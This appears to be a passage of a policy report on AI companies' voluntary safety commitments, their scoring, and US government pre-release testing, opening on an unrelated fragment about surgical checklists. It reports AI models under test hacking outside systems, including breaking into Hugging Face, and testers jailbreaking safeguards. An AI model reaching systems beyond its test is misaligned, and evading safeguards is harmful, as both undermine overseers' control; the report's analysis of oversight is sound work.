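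Reviews of the wider research are inconclusive. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* examined 25 studies and found no consistent benefit. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* covers 13 studies published between 2009 and 2021, none of them a randomised trial.

The best evidence on the early effects of a government requiring hospitals to report their use of a checklist comes from Ontario, where very little changed in the first few months. Scotland and South Carolina are better guides to what hospitals can achieve over several years with continued support, though neither isolates the checklist's effect. These results are compatible if the benefit comes mainly from changes in how a team works, which a reporting rule alone is unlikely to produce. Ontario did not require formal team training. Apart from the eight-hospital study, the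 studies Urbach and colleagues cite that found large effects involved either extensive team training or a much longer set of checklists that covered care up to discharge.

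## AI companies' voluntary safety commitments, 2023 to 2026

In July 2023 the US government secured eight safety promises from AI companies. The first seven signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (White House, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Only one of the promises committed the companies to publish anything about their models, and nobody was responsible for checking whether they kept the others. Ontario had at least required its hospitals to publish how often they used the checklist.

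*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) was the first systematic check, two years later. It scored every signatory on what it had disclosed by the end of 2024.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Have staff and outsiders attack models to find dangers before release | 35% |
| Share information about risks with other companies and governments | 53% |
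| Protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work | 17% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Label AI-generated sound and images, for example with watermarks | 92% |
| Publish models' abilities, limits and appropriate uses | 64% |
| Research risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy | 55% |
| Use AI for major problems such as disease and climate change | 35% |

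### Scoring the promises

Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's own words. One indicator was whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They searched each company's published documents for evidence and ignored leaks and press reports. Across 16 companies, that made 480 scores, of which 256 (53%) were positive. OpenAI did best, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), and Apple did worst, with four (13%).

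The paper's headline figure for protecting model weights is 17%, but the figure in its results section is 23%. The difference comes from Palantir, a data-analysis company, which gets full marks in the paper's tables but zero in its text. The lower figure is probably right, since according to the text no company got full marks and only Anthropic disclosed an insider-threat programme.

All 16 companies published what their models could do, which also helps market them, but only five published safety evaluations. Eight disclosed that they had outsiders test their models by attacking them, and only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their testing covered every type of risk named in the commitments.

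### From seven signatories to sixteen

Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed the White House commitments in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. The July 2023 text had applied to models more powerful than any yet released, so much of it might never have applied to a company whose models stayed less powerful than the leading ones. For the September group, the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best.

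The promises were otherwise almost the same, so this was a small natural experiment in scaling up, in which mainly the participants changed. The first seven signatories averaged 69%. The average falls to 56% with the next eight included, and to 53% with Apple. All the scores date from the end of 2024, so the fall comes entirely from who was added, and the scores cannot show whether the first seven became more or less careful as others joined.

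Time doesn't explain much of the gap. The July group had about 17 months to publish its evidence and the September group had 15, yet the September group averaged only 45%. Lack of time is a more plausible explanation for Apple, which had five months.

Wang and colleagues also compare the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for companies that build advanced AI, with the other ten companies. Members averaged 74% and non-members 41%, and every member outscored every non-member. But this comparison largely repeats the one between early and late signatories, because all six members were among the first seven companies to sign. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the average for the September group, so the only early signatories with high scores were Forum members.

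Membership in the Forum may have helped a little, since the Forum publishes guidance on safety practices and belonging to it was the main way to earn one of the 30 points. It seems more likely that the same companies would have scored well anyway, because they build frontier models and employ people to write safety reports, and the July text used several of their models as its benchmark. This is selection into the pilot, so anyone who judged the commitments by the first seven companies would have expected too much of the next nine.

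### What a score measures

Some of the later signatories scored badly because some commitments did not suit their business. Wang and colleagues note that protecting model weights makes little sense for a company that hardly develops models. Such a company still gets zero on that commitment, while a company that makes no audio or image models gets full marks for labelling their output. Half of the 16 companies earned their labelling points this way, which accounts for 32 of the 256 positive scores. Without the labelling commitment, the overall average falls to 47% and the average for the ten non-members to 33%.

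The scores also required a lot of judgement, since a promise to "protect children", for example, can be read in many ways. Two researchers scored everything independently and disagreed on 117 of the 480 items, or about seven per company. The whole team then settled these disagreements. The difference between OpenAI's 83% and Anthropic's 80% is therefore too small to be meaningful, but the 34-point gap between members and non-members is too large to be explained by such disagreements.

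A more serious limit is that the scores measure only what companies disclose. A company may guard its model weights well and say nothing, since describing the defences could help a thief, so the 17% score for protecting weights is weaker evidence of neglect than it looks. The 34% score for rewarding outsiders who find flaws, a measure on which eight of the 16 companies scored zero, is stronger evidence, because a company that offers such rewards has a strong reason to publicise them in order to attract reports.

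The opposite error is also possible, as it was with Ontario's checklists. A company could have received credit for publicly describing a safety team that had little influence, because the scoring had no equivalent of the back-checks in Gujarat.

Even complete information about what companies did would not show whether the commitments caused it, because there was no comparison group and nobody scored the companies before they signed. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, were testing their models for dangerous abilities in early 2023, before they signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories publish a report, perhaps six months after signing, on what they did for each commitment and what they changed because of it. Such reports would help, but they would rely on companies' accounts of their own motives.

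### The Seoul commitments

The next round of commitments was easier to check. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework had to define the thresholds at which the company would consider risks intolerable and explain what it would do as its models approached them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

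Nine of the 16 had also signed the White House commitments. The others included Mistral in France, Naver and Samsung in South Korea, Zhipu in China and Elon Musk's xAI. Four more companies joined later, for a total of 20. By December 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had counted 12 companies with published frameworks, ten of them from the original 16.

All six members of the Frontier Model Forum had published a framework, compared with four of the other ten original signatories. This resembles the earlier result for the White House commitments and makes it more credible, because publication is easier to verify than compliance with those vaguer commitments. Counts from 2026 no longer measure voluntary compliance, because in January California began requiring the largest developers to publish a framework.

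Most of the published frameworks describe what a company plans to do when its models become much more dangerous. Few companies had reached that point by the Paris summit, and such promises are easy to keep until a company does.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had made the best-known promise of this kind before the Seoul summit, in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. The company committed to pause training more powerful models, or delay their release, if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place in time. This commitment applied regardless of what other companies did.

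The policy did affect Anthropic's behaviour while the burden of complying was moderate. In May 2025, the company released Claude Opus 4 with stricter security and stronger filters to stop it from helping people make weapons, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold requiring these protections. In February 2026, version 3 of the policy removed the unilateral commitment to pause.

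Anthropic gave several reasons. It argued that if one careful company stopped training models while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful company would be less able to do safety research on the most advanced models. Its tests had often failed to establish whether a model was past a threshold. Some of the safeguards planned for later models, such as security against the best-resourced governments, might be beyond any single company. The government action it had hoped for in 2023 had not come. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training would not have helped anyone.

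The new version of Anthropic's safety policy separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to publish regular reports on risk and a list of safety goals. It would still consider a delay if it believed both that it was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Critics reply that the promise was meant for exactly this kind of competition. It was foreseeable in 2023 that rivals might not pause, and a company that will stop only when it is ahead can usually find a reason to think it isn't. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, welcomed the emphasis on public reporting but warned in TIME that without firm thresholds, danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that triggers an alarm.

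Anthropic may well be right that pausing alone would achieve little. That suggests the original promise was a mistake, but it doesn't make the company's current promises more reliable. The change was also less abrupt than it sounds, because earlier versions of its policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added a similar exception to its own framework in April 2025.

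This single case, with no comparison group, is a limited test of whether companies keep their promises as doing so becomes harder. Anthropic rewrote the commitment before it publicly had to choose between pausing and breaking it, so there was no visible breach. Such promises may usually end this way. A company that writes its own rule can amend it when compliance is about to become difficult, and a record of compliance from easier years will not show in advance that this will happen.

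### The accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump signed a new set of promises with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls the document the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Its formal title is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and "super intelligence" is the term Trump now uses for AI.

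The text takes up one page. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into systems.
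- An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The promise about hacking was a response to recent incidents, disclosed by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, in which models under test reached systems outside the test.

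In some ways the accord goes further than the 2023 commitments, which covered particular activities such as testing a model or running a reward scheme. The accord assigns people to check whether such activities work and lets them report to the board. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a *New York Times* report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI's executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that heard directly from the safety team would be a sensible remedy.

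However, only five of the 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments signed the accord, and those five had an average score of 71% in 2024. Microsoft and Amazon, which had scored 73% and 67%, did not sign, although they sent Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos to the lunch where the others agreed the text, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*.

*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea for the pledge to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who signed it and wrote most of it. He began planning it at a state dinner the week before and sent round a draft, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped win over the other guests. Companies will probably keep rules they drafted themselves more willingly than rules imposed on them, but they are also unlikely to draft rules they would find hard to keep.

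### Deadlines without penalties

The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no enforcement mechanism and at first had no timetable. On December 3 his administration's AI task force met the six companies and agreed on the first deadlines, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By the end of December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By the end of January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls.

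The board committees come last, and the commitment to have them meet is worded more softly. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim to" have the committees meet by January 31 to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

These deadlines are useful because outsiders will be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor, though they will learn much less about what the auditor does. The deadline for hiring the auditor also falls a month before the standards it is supposed to check are due, and those standards are the company's own. As in Gujarat before the reform, the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor. How much the auditor gets to see also depends on the access each company grants.

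### Supporters and critics

Supporters mostly defend the accord as a quick first step. Zuckerberg called it "a start", and so did Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who added that ways to address the risks were still under discussion. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, treated it more as an achievement, writing that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. In Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the engineering professor Shri Narayanan sees a balance between regulation and the freedom needed for innovation, including innovation in safety. The libertarian Cato Institute is more guarded. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) calls the framework a positive step in many ways but says it leaves other questions unanswered.

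The best argument for the accord is that nothing else was available at the federal level. Duball notes that Trump opposes new AI legislation and Congress is at an impasse. Within ten weeks of signing, six companies had agreed to dates for hiring auditors. Voluntary rules also let companies try different methods before a law requires one, which is a reasonable use of a pilot if someone compares the results.

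Critics object to relying on companies' goodwill. Robin Jia, a computer scientist quoted by Rugaber and colleagues, doubts that it is wise to trust self-policing so much when hacking incidents will have greater consequences as models improve. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wants legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers. Congressman Ro Khanna welcomes independent auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency rather than to the company's leaders, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Sacks answers that existing law already punishes negligent companies, but safety advocates reply that it does so only after the damage is done.

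Khanna's proposal addresses the main weakness. A board committee can dismiss a negligent manager, but its members also have a duty to the company, and a finding that would delay a major product goes against the interests of the people who receive it. The nurses' attendance records in Udaipur failed for a similar reason.

The accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time. In 2023, the White House promised to pursue bipartisan legislation, and the companies agreed to keep their commitments until regulation replaced them. Three years later, there was still no such federal law.

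### From promises to legal duties

California and the European Union have made some of these promises compulsory. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework, as the Seoul signatories had promised to do, and follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model, tell the state about serious safety incidents (usually within 15 days), and protect employees who raise concerns.

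SB 53 makes it illegal for a company to break its published framework, but leaves most of the framework's content to the company. A developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment would have been lawful under these rules if it explained the change. The law is a real but limited improvement, since a company that could once quietly ignore a promise must now change it openly.

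The law's highest fine is $1 million per violation, while Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking new investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Bad publicity and private lawsuits may deter companies more than the fines. The law requires companies to describe how far outsiders took part in assessing risks, but it does not require an outside audit. California passed a separate law on audit standards in September 2026, the first of its kind according to The News International.

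Evidence about compliance comes mainly from disputes. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with a new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a high risk for cyberattacks, and the group argued that the company's own framework therefore required extra protection against misbehaviour by the model itself. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also act independently for long periods, but conceded that its wording was ambiguous. The vagueness that troubled Wang and colleagues therefore remains a problem even under a binding law if the company writes the rules it must follow.

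In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Duball, the plaintiffs in a class-action lawsuit filed afterwards rely mainly on a state law against unauthorised computer access, but also cite the transparency act to argue that the models' autonomy is no defence.

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, with stricter duties for the most powerful models. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties, but the act applies to companies whether or not they sign the code. Signatories with the most powerful models agree to assess and reduce serious risks and to send the EU's AI Office a report before each release. They also agree to have independent evaluators test each model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot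 find qualified evaluators. Under the act's timetable, the European Commission could impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover from August 2026.

The AI Office can demand information that companies have not made public, so it could in principle check whether they do what they describe, which Wang and colleagues could not do in their public scoring exercise. But the full reports are confidential, so outsiders can see who signed much more easily than how well the signatories comply.

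Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI signed the whole EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the EU's AI Act. Fourteen months later, its chief executive drafted the American accord. Meta is still bound by the act and must show compliance in some other way. Microsoft and Amazon, by contrast, took on no duty when they declined to sign the American accord.

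## Government testing of AI models before release

Under a testing agreement, government staff examine a company's model, whereas the early safety commitments relied mostly on companies to report on themselves. Britain and the United States began this testing as a voluntary arrangement with a few leading companies. In the summer of 2026, the US government tried to turn it into a standing system. Within a month, the government had forced one company to withdraw two models and persuaded another to limit a release.

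### The agreements of 2024

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of the first international summit on AI safety. The United States set up an institute with the same name inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In August 2024 the US institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They did not require anyone to publish test results, and they did not cover other leading developers.

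That autumn, the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They looked at whether the models could help with cyberattacks, biology and AI development. For example, o1 solved 45% of 40 hacking exercises, compared with 35% for the best earlier model. The institutes also tried to get Claude to answer questions that its safeguards should have blocked, and usually succeeded.

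They published reports on both models only after the companies had released them, about four weeks later for Claude and two weeks later for o1. The reports described the findings as preliminary because time and resources had been limited, but did not give the length of the tests in days. Neither report mentioned any change to a release, even though the safeguards on one of the models had mostly failed.

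Later tests did change some products. In 2025 the US testers found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. Together, the flaws could have let an attacker take control of that computer. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, though the product was already on sale. British testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of ways around its safeguards against biological misuse, and some of these reports led to fixes. Anthropic also rebuilt part of its safeguards after government testers got past them.

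The pilot therefore produced good evidence that outside testers find flaws that developers have missed. But a company would want to know about these flaws, since a quick repair costs much less than a public attack. No government test from this period is known to have delayed or stopped a release, so the pilot could not show how a company would respond to a finding that did.

### New names and more companies

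Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned the US institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both changes moved the emphasis towards security threats such as hacking and weapons. CAISI kept the role of testing models under voluntary agreements. It also began to evaluate Chinese models, which it could do without an agreement if the developer had published the weights.

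By late 2025 the British institute had tested more than 30 models, though some were already on the market. CAISI went from two developers to five in May 2026, when Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Under these agreements a developer may hand over a model with its safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. A model that refuses to write an attack may still be able to write one, and testers who see only the refusal learn little about what happens if someone gets past it.

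All five developers had signed the Seoul commitments of 2024. Testing expanded to more companies, but these were already cooperating, which is the easiest kind of scale-up.

### The order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected partners. The Trump administration began work on an executive order. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, says Trump was due to sign a draft on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. A scaled-back version, Executive Order 14409, followed on June 2. It reduced the government's time with each new model from the draft's 90 days to 30, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*.

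*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) instructs several departments to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", within 60 days. Within the same period, they must design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days.

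After those 30 days, the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners" that the government helps to choose, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The public usually gets the model later still, so, as Fenwick points out, the delay to a general release can be longer than 30 days.

### Two models withdrawn

Anthropic released two new models on June 9. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of partners for defensive work. Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards, went to the public. On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic could no longer give any foreign national access to either model, including its own foreign employees. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

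Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), written by lawyers who advise government contractors, estimates that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply with the government's directive. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

The cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Accounts differ on how serious it was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the technique only got the model to identify some software flaws and, in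 one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on older and weaker models, including some from other companies. Several found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same code.

The public evidence supports Anthropic's account better than the government's. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and its first statement did not mention the exploit code. But it named the models it tested, so others could check its claim, while the government published no evidence. According to Spencer Fane, more than 80 cybersecurity executives also said in an open letter that the threat was overstated.

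Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocked more harmless requests from programmers. The Commerce Department restored some US organisations' access to Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the remaining controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1, as Bove (2026) also reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. In return, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to work beside the testers, and computing power for their research. The department reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises, and set no criteria for doing so.

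Anthropic says that the US government, the British institute, private testers and its own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, without finding a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks. CAISI later tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, and it was testing the safeguards while another part of the department withdrew the model because of a private company's report.

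This case has the same weakness as Udaipur, in that no rule connected a test result to a decision. In Udaipur, officials had clear records of absent nurses and chose not to impose the penalties. Here, officials imposed a very severe penalty that, as far as anyone outside knows, their own testers' findings did not call for. Nobody needed a rule connecting results to decisions while the agreements covered only findings that companies were happy to fix.

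### A limited release and an unpublished framework

Next, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, to only about 20 companies on June 26, after showing it to the government for about a month. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved each company, and that OpenAI had expected it might need to stagger the release but had not expected limits this severe. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* put it more mildly, saying that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, and added that such a process should not become the long-term default. OpenAI made the model generally available on July 9.

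In July, CNBC reported that the administration had begun deciding which organisations got early access to the most advanced models, which Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided themselves. A White House official replied that the government does not approve releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reprint of the CNBC story. Later that month, Google said that it too had given the government a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, before release.

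The administration finished the framework in early August, just after the order's deadline. Reporters could not get details of what the tests would measure or how officials would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*; CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The next day, August 4, officials went through the framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and others at the White House. A reporter was told there were no plans to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

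The known details of the framework come from people who were briefed on it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that it covers closed models, which people can use only through the developer's own service, if they are state-of-the-art and pose a national-security risk. One person familiar with the briefing said it defined neither term. Developers are to submit a model when it is almost ready for launch. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, and even the company's own employees would have limited access to it.

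That last rule could be valuable because companies often use a new model internally for weeks before they release it, and a test done only before the public launch does nothing about harm during that time. Asking for a nearly finished model lets testers learn more about the version people will use, but it also makes each day of delay more expensive, because by then the developer has announced dates, trained sales staff and bought computing power.

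### Who sets the threshold

Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government systems, sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. The director must first consult several other officials. The Commerce Department, acting through NIST, is among those consulted on the tests and the framework, but it leads neither. Nolan reports that a mix of officials, not a single agency, will carry out the reviews.

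| | Agreements from 2024 | Framework of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead body | US institute at NIST, now CAISI | NSA and other departments |
| Developers | Two at first, five by May 2026 | Any with a covered closed model |
| What the tests cover | Hacking, biology, AI development, safeguards | Hacking ability, to set the threshold |
| Length of test | Limited, but not stated | Up to 30 days |
| What the public can see | Reports on two models in 2024 | Not even the rules |

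In Kenya, the government tested contract teachers under two employers and found that the employer mattered. The American scale-up of AI testing has changed the implementer from CAISI to the NSA without any such comparison. What CAISI learned in two years of working with developers may help the NSA, but the early tests depended on developers' good relations with a standards agency that had no power to punish anyone. The NSA has much deeper expertise in hacking but less obvious expertise in biology, and a model that was dangerous only in biology might never reach a threshold based on cyber tests.

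The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official sets the standard and judges who meets it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres such as MITRE, which already hold security clearances and do not depend on developers for money, check the assessments, while the government keeps the final decision. These checks would resemble the back-checks that Gujarat left out of its state-wide scheme.

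### Whether testing is still voluntary

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Just Security, a legal site, argues that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement anyway without using an existing statute or asking Congress for a new one. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI has described its limits on GPT-5.6 as voluntary, in contrast to what happened to Anthropic.

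Critics reply that the system works like a licence, whatever it is called. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made this argument on June 26, the day of OpenAI's limited release. Adam Conner makes the fullest version of it in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He concedes that no single step created a licensing regime, but argues that the government now sets the standard, chooses who gets early access and influences release dates. He adds that every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic ten days after the order disclaimed any licensing. When OpenAI got permission for a wide launch in July, Axios called it a "green light".

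In *The Many Open Questions*, an essay for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) adds that in October the public still did not know which models the framework covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. The second question matters a great deal to Britain because its institute depends on American companies for the models it tests. Taken literally, the June directive would have barred British testers too.

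Conner is convincing about the pressure on companies, but less so when he writes that the administration punishes them for not complying with its requests. According to the public record, Anthropic had not refused to let the government test its models. It had cooperated for months and lost them anyway. Other developers may therefore conclude that taking part does not protect them, more than that they must take part. That is a worse incentive for a voluntary scheme, since giving testers more access also gives them more chances to find something that could be used against the company.

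The disclaimer and the critics' reading can both be true. The order created no licence, and the Commerce Department did not need it to, because the department already had powers over exports. If a leading developer released a covered model without offering it for review and suffered no consequences, that would be good evidence that the framework is voluntary. But outsiders could not recognise such a case while the threshold and the list of covered models are secret.

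This pressure makes it harder to learn from the pilot. In 2024, participation was at least some evidence that companies found testing tolerable, but after June 2026 it may show only that they fear the alternative.

Some critics think the order does too little. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks the order contains most of what a workable system needs but should have made it mandatory. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if a major developer declines to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law, with clear rules that apply equally to every developer.

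### Secrecy and its critics

Governments have good reasons to keep some of this secret. A test of hacking ability may use real flaws that nobody has repaired yet, and publishing it would reveal them to attackers. It would also show hostile governments which attacks American officials fear most. Developers could train a model to do badly on tests they had seen, or the questions could end up in its training data by accident. Secrecy also helped in Gujarat, where the back-checks worked partly because auditors did not know which readings would be repeated.

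These reasons apply to test questions but much less to the rest of the framework, such as who conducts a review, how long it can last, what a company can do if it disagrees, and how an organisation becomes a trusted partner. Gujarat's auditors knew the rules and the penalties, but not where the checks would happen. The Federation of American Scientists accepts a classified benchmark but wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. Officials have not explained why the whole framework should be secret. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Forlini quotes, called the decision "baffling" and objected to regulating such an important technology with rules that are secret and voluntary.

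Even a published numerical threshold would have gaps. California's law relies on the amount of computing power used in training, which is easy to measure, but Tech Policy Press points out that developers can stay just under such a limit or improve a model cheaply after training. It recommends treating any trigger, published or classified, as a first screen, followed by tests of dangerous abilities and incident reports.

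Smaller developers worry most about how the framework will affect competition. Only a handful of companies were present when officials introduced it, according to Nolan. The framework appears to exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. That spares their developers a delay of up to a month, which could help them catch up. But some fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved", and they don't know whether they would be allowed to submit their own. The exclusion also applies to the Chinese open-weight models that worry US officials most, although a voluntary American framework could hardly have covered those.

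Critics from several political camps have objected. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expects something more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's rules. Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency in charge, so that Congress and the public can question it. On August 3, five senators asked the administration which standards and legal powers it would use to restrict a model, and how a company could challenge a decision. They also asked how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger, which was the point in dispute in June.

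### How many models the testers could handle

Even a well-designed test is useful only if someone has time to do it. The average number of models under test at once is the number of releases per year multiplied by the length of a test in years. The release numbers here are invented. With 24 covered releases a year and a 30-day test:

24 × 30 / 365 = 2.0 models at once

With 240 releases a year, the government would be testing about 20 models at once on average. If each test needed a team of ten people, also an invented figure, it would need 20 testers for 24 releases a year and 200 for 240. If it had only enough staff for two tests at a time, each of the 240 models would get about three days. Under the rejected 90-day window, even 24 releases a year would have meant testing about six models at once, triple the workload.

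The average also understates the need, because releases are not evenly spaced. If 24 releases fell at random through the year, four or more models would be under test about one seventh of the time. In practice, releases cluster because companies hurry to respond to each other's launches. In June 2026, the government was examining GPT-5.6 while still arguing with Anthropic about Fable 5.

Whether the actual number is closer to 24 or 240 will depend on definitions that are not public. If the framework covers only the few models that advance the state of the art, 24 may be too many. But GPT-5.6 came in three versions, and Anthropic's new classifier needed its own test although the model had not changed. If every version and every major change to a safeguard counts, the total could rise quickly even with no new developers.

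Little is known about the staff available for testing. The British institute has had roughly £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. They could fill about ten of the hypothetical ten-person teams if they all did only testing, but many do research. Congress set aside up to $10 million for the US institute in 2024. At an assumed $250,000 per person, that pays for 40 people, or four teams, with nothing left for computing. The NSA is far larger, but its staffing is secret. Order 14409 provides no new money, and the Congressional Research Service says it is unclear what resources are available for the tests. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that there had been "no hiring of experts that you need to do this work", according to PYMNTS.

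The best reply is that software will do most of the testing. AI systems can attack a model's safeguards around the clock, try far more variations than a human team, and repeat the same tests on the next model at little extra cost. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing on high-end chips to search automatically for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and says this revealed patterns that human testers could not have found. If software can do nine tenths of the work, testing 240 releases a year could take 20 testers instead of 200.

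This would probably help a great deal with routine checks, but it only moves some of the cost. At a hypothetical price of $1.50 an hour, OpenAI's search would have cost just over $1 million. Doing the same for 24 models would cost about $25 million a year, two and a half times the US institute's 2024 budget. Prices are falling, and a government need not repeat everything a developer has done. Developers can also provide resources, as Anthropic has offered to do with its own computing power and staff. But then the testers' capacity depends on the companies they test, and in Gujarat, auditors paid by the factories they inspected often reported pollution as lower than it was.

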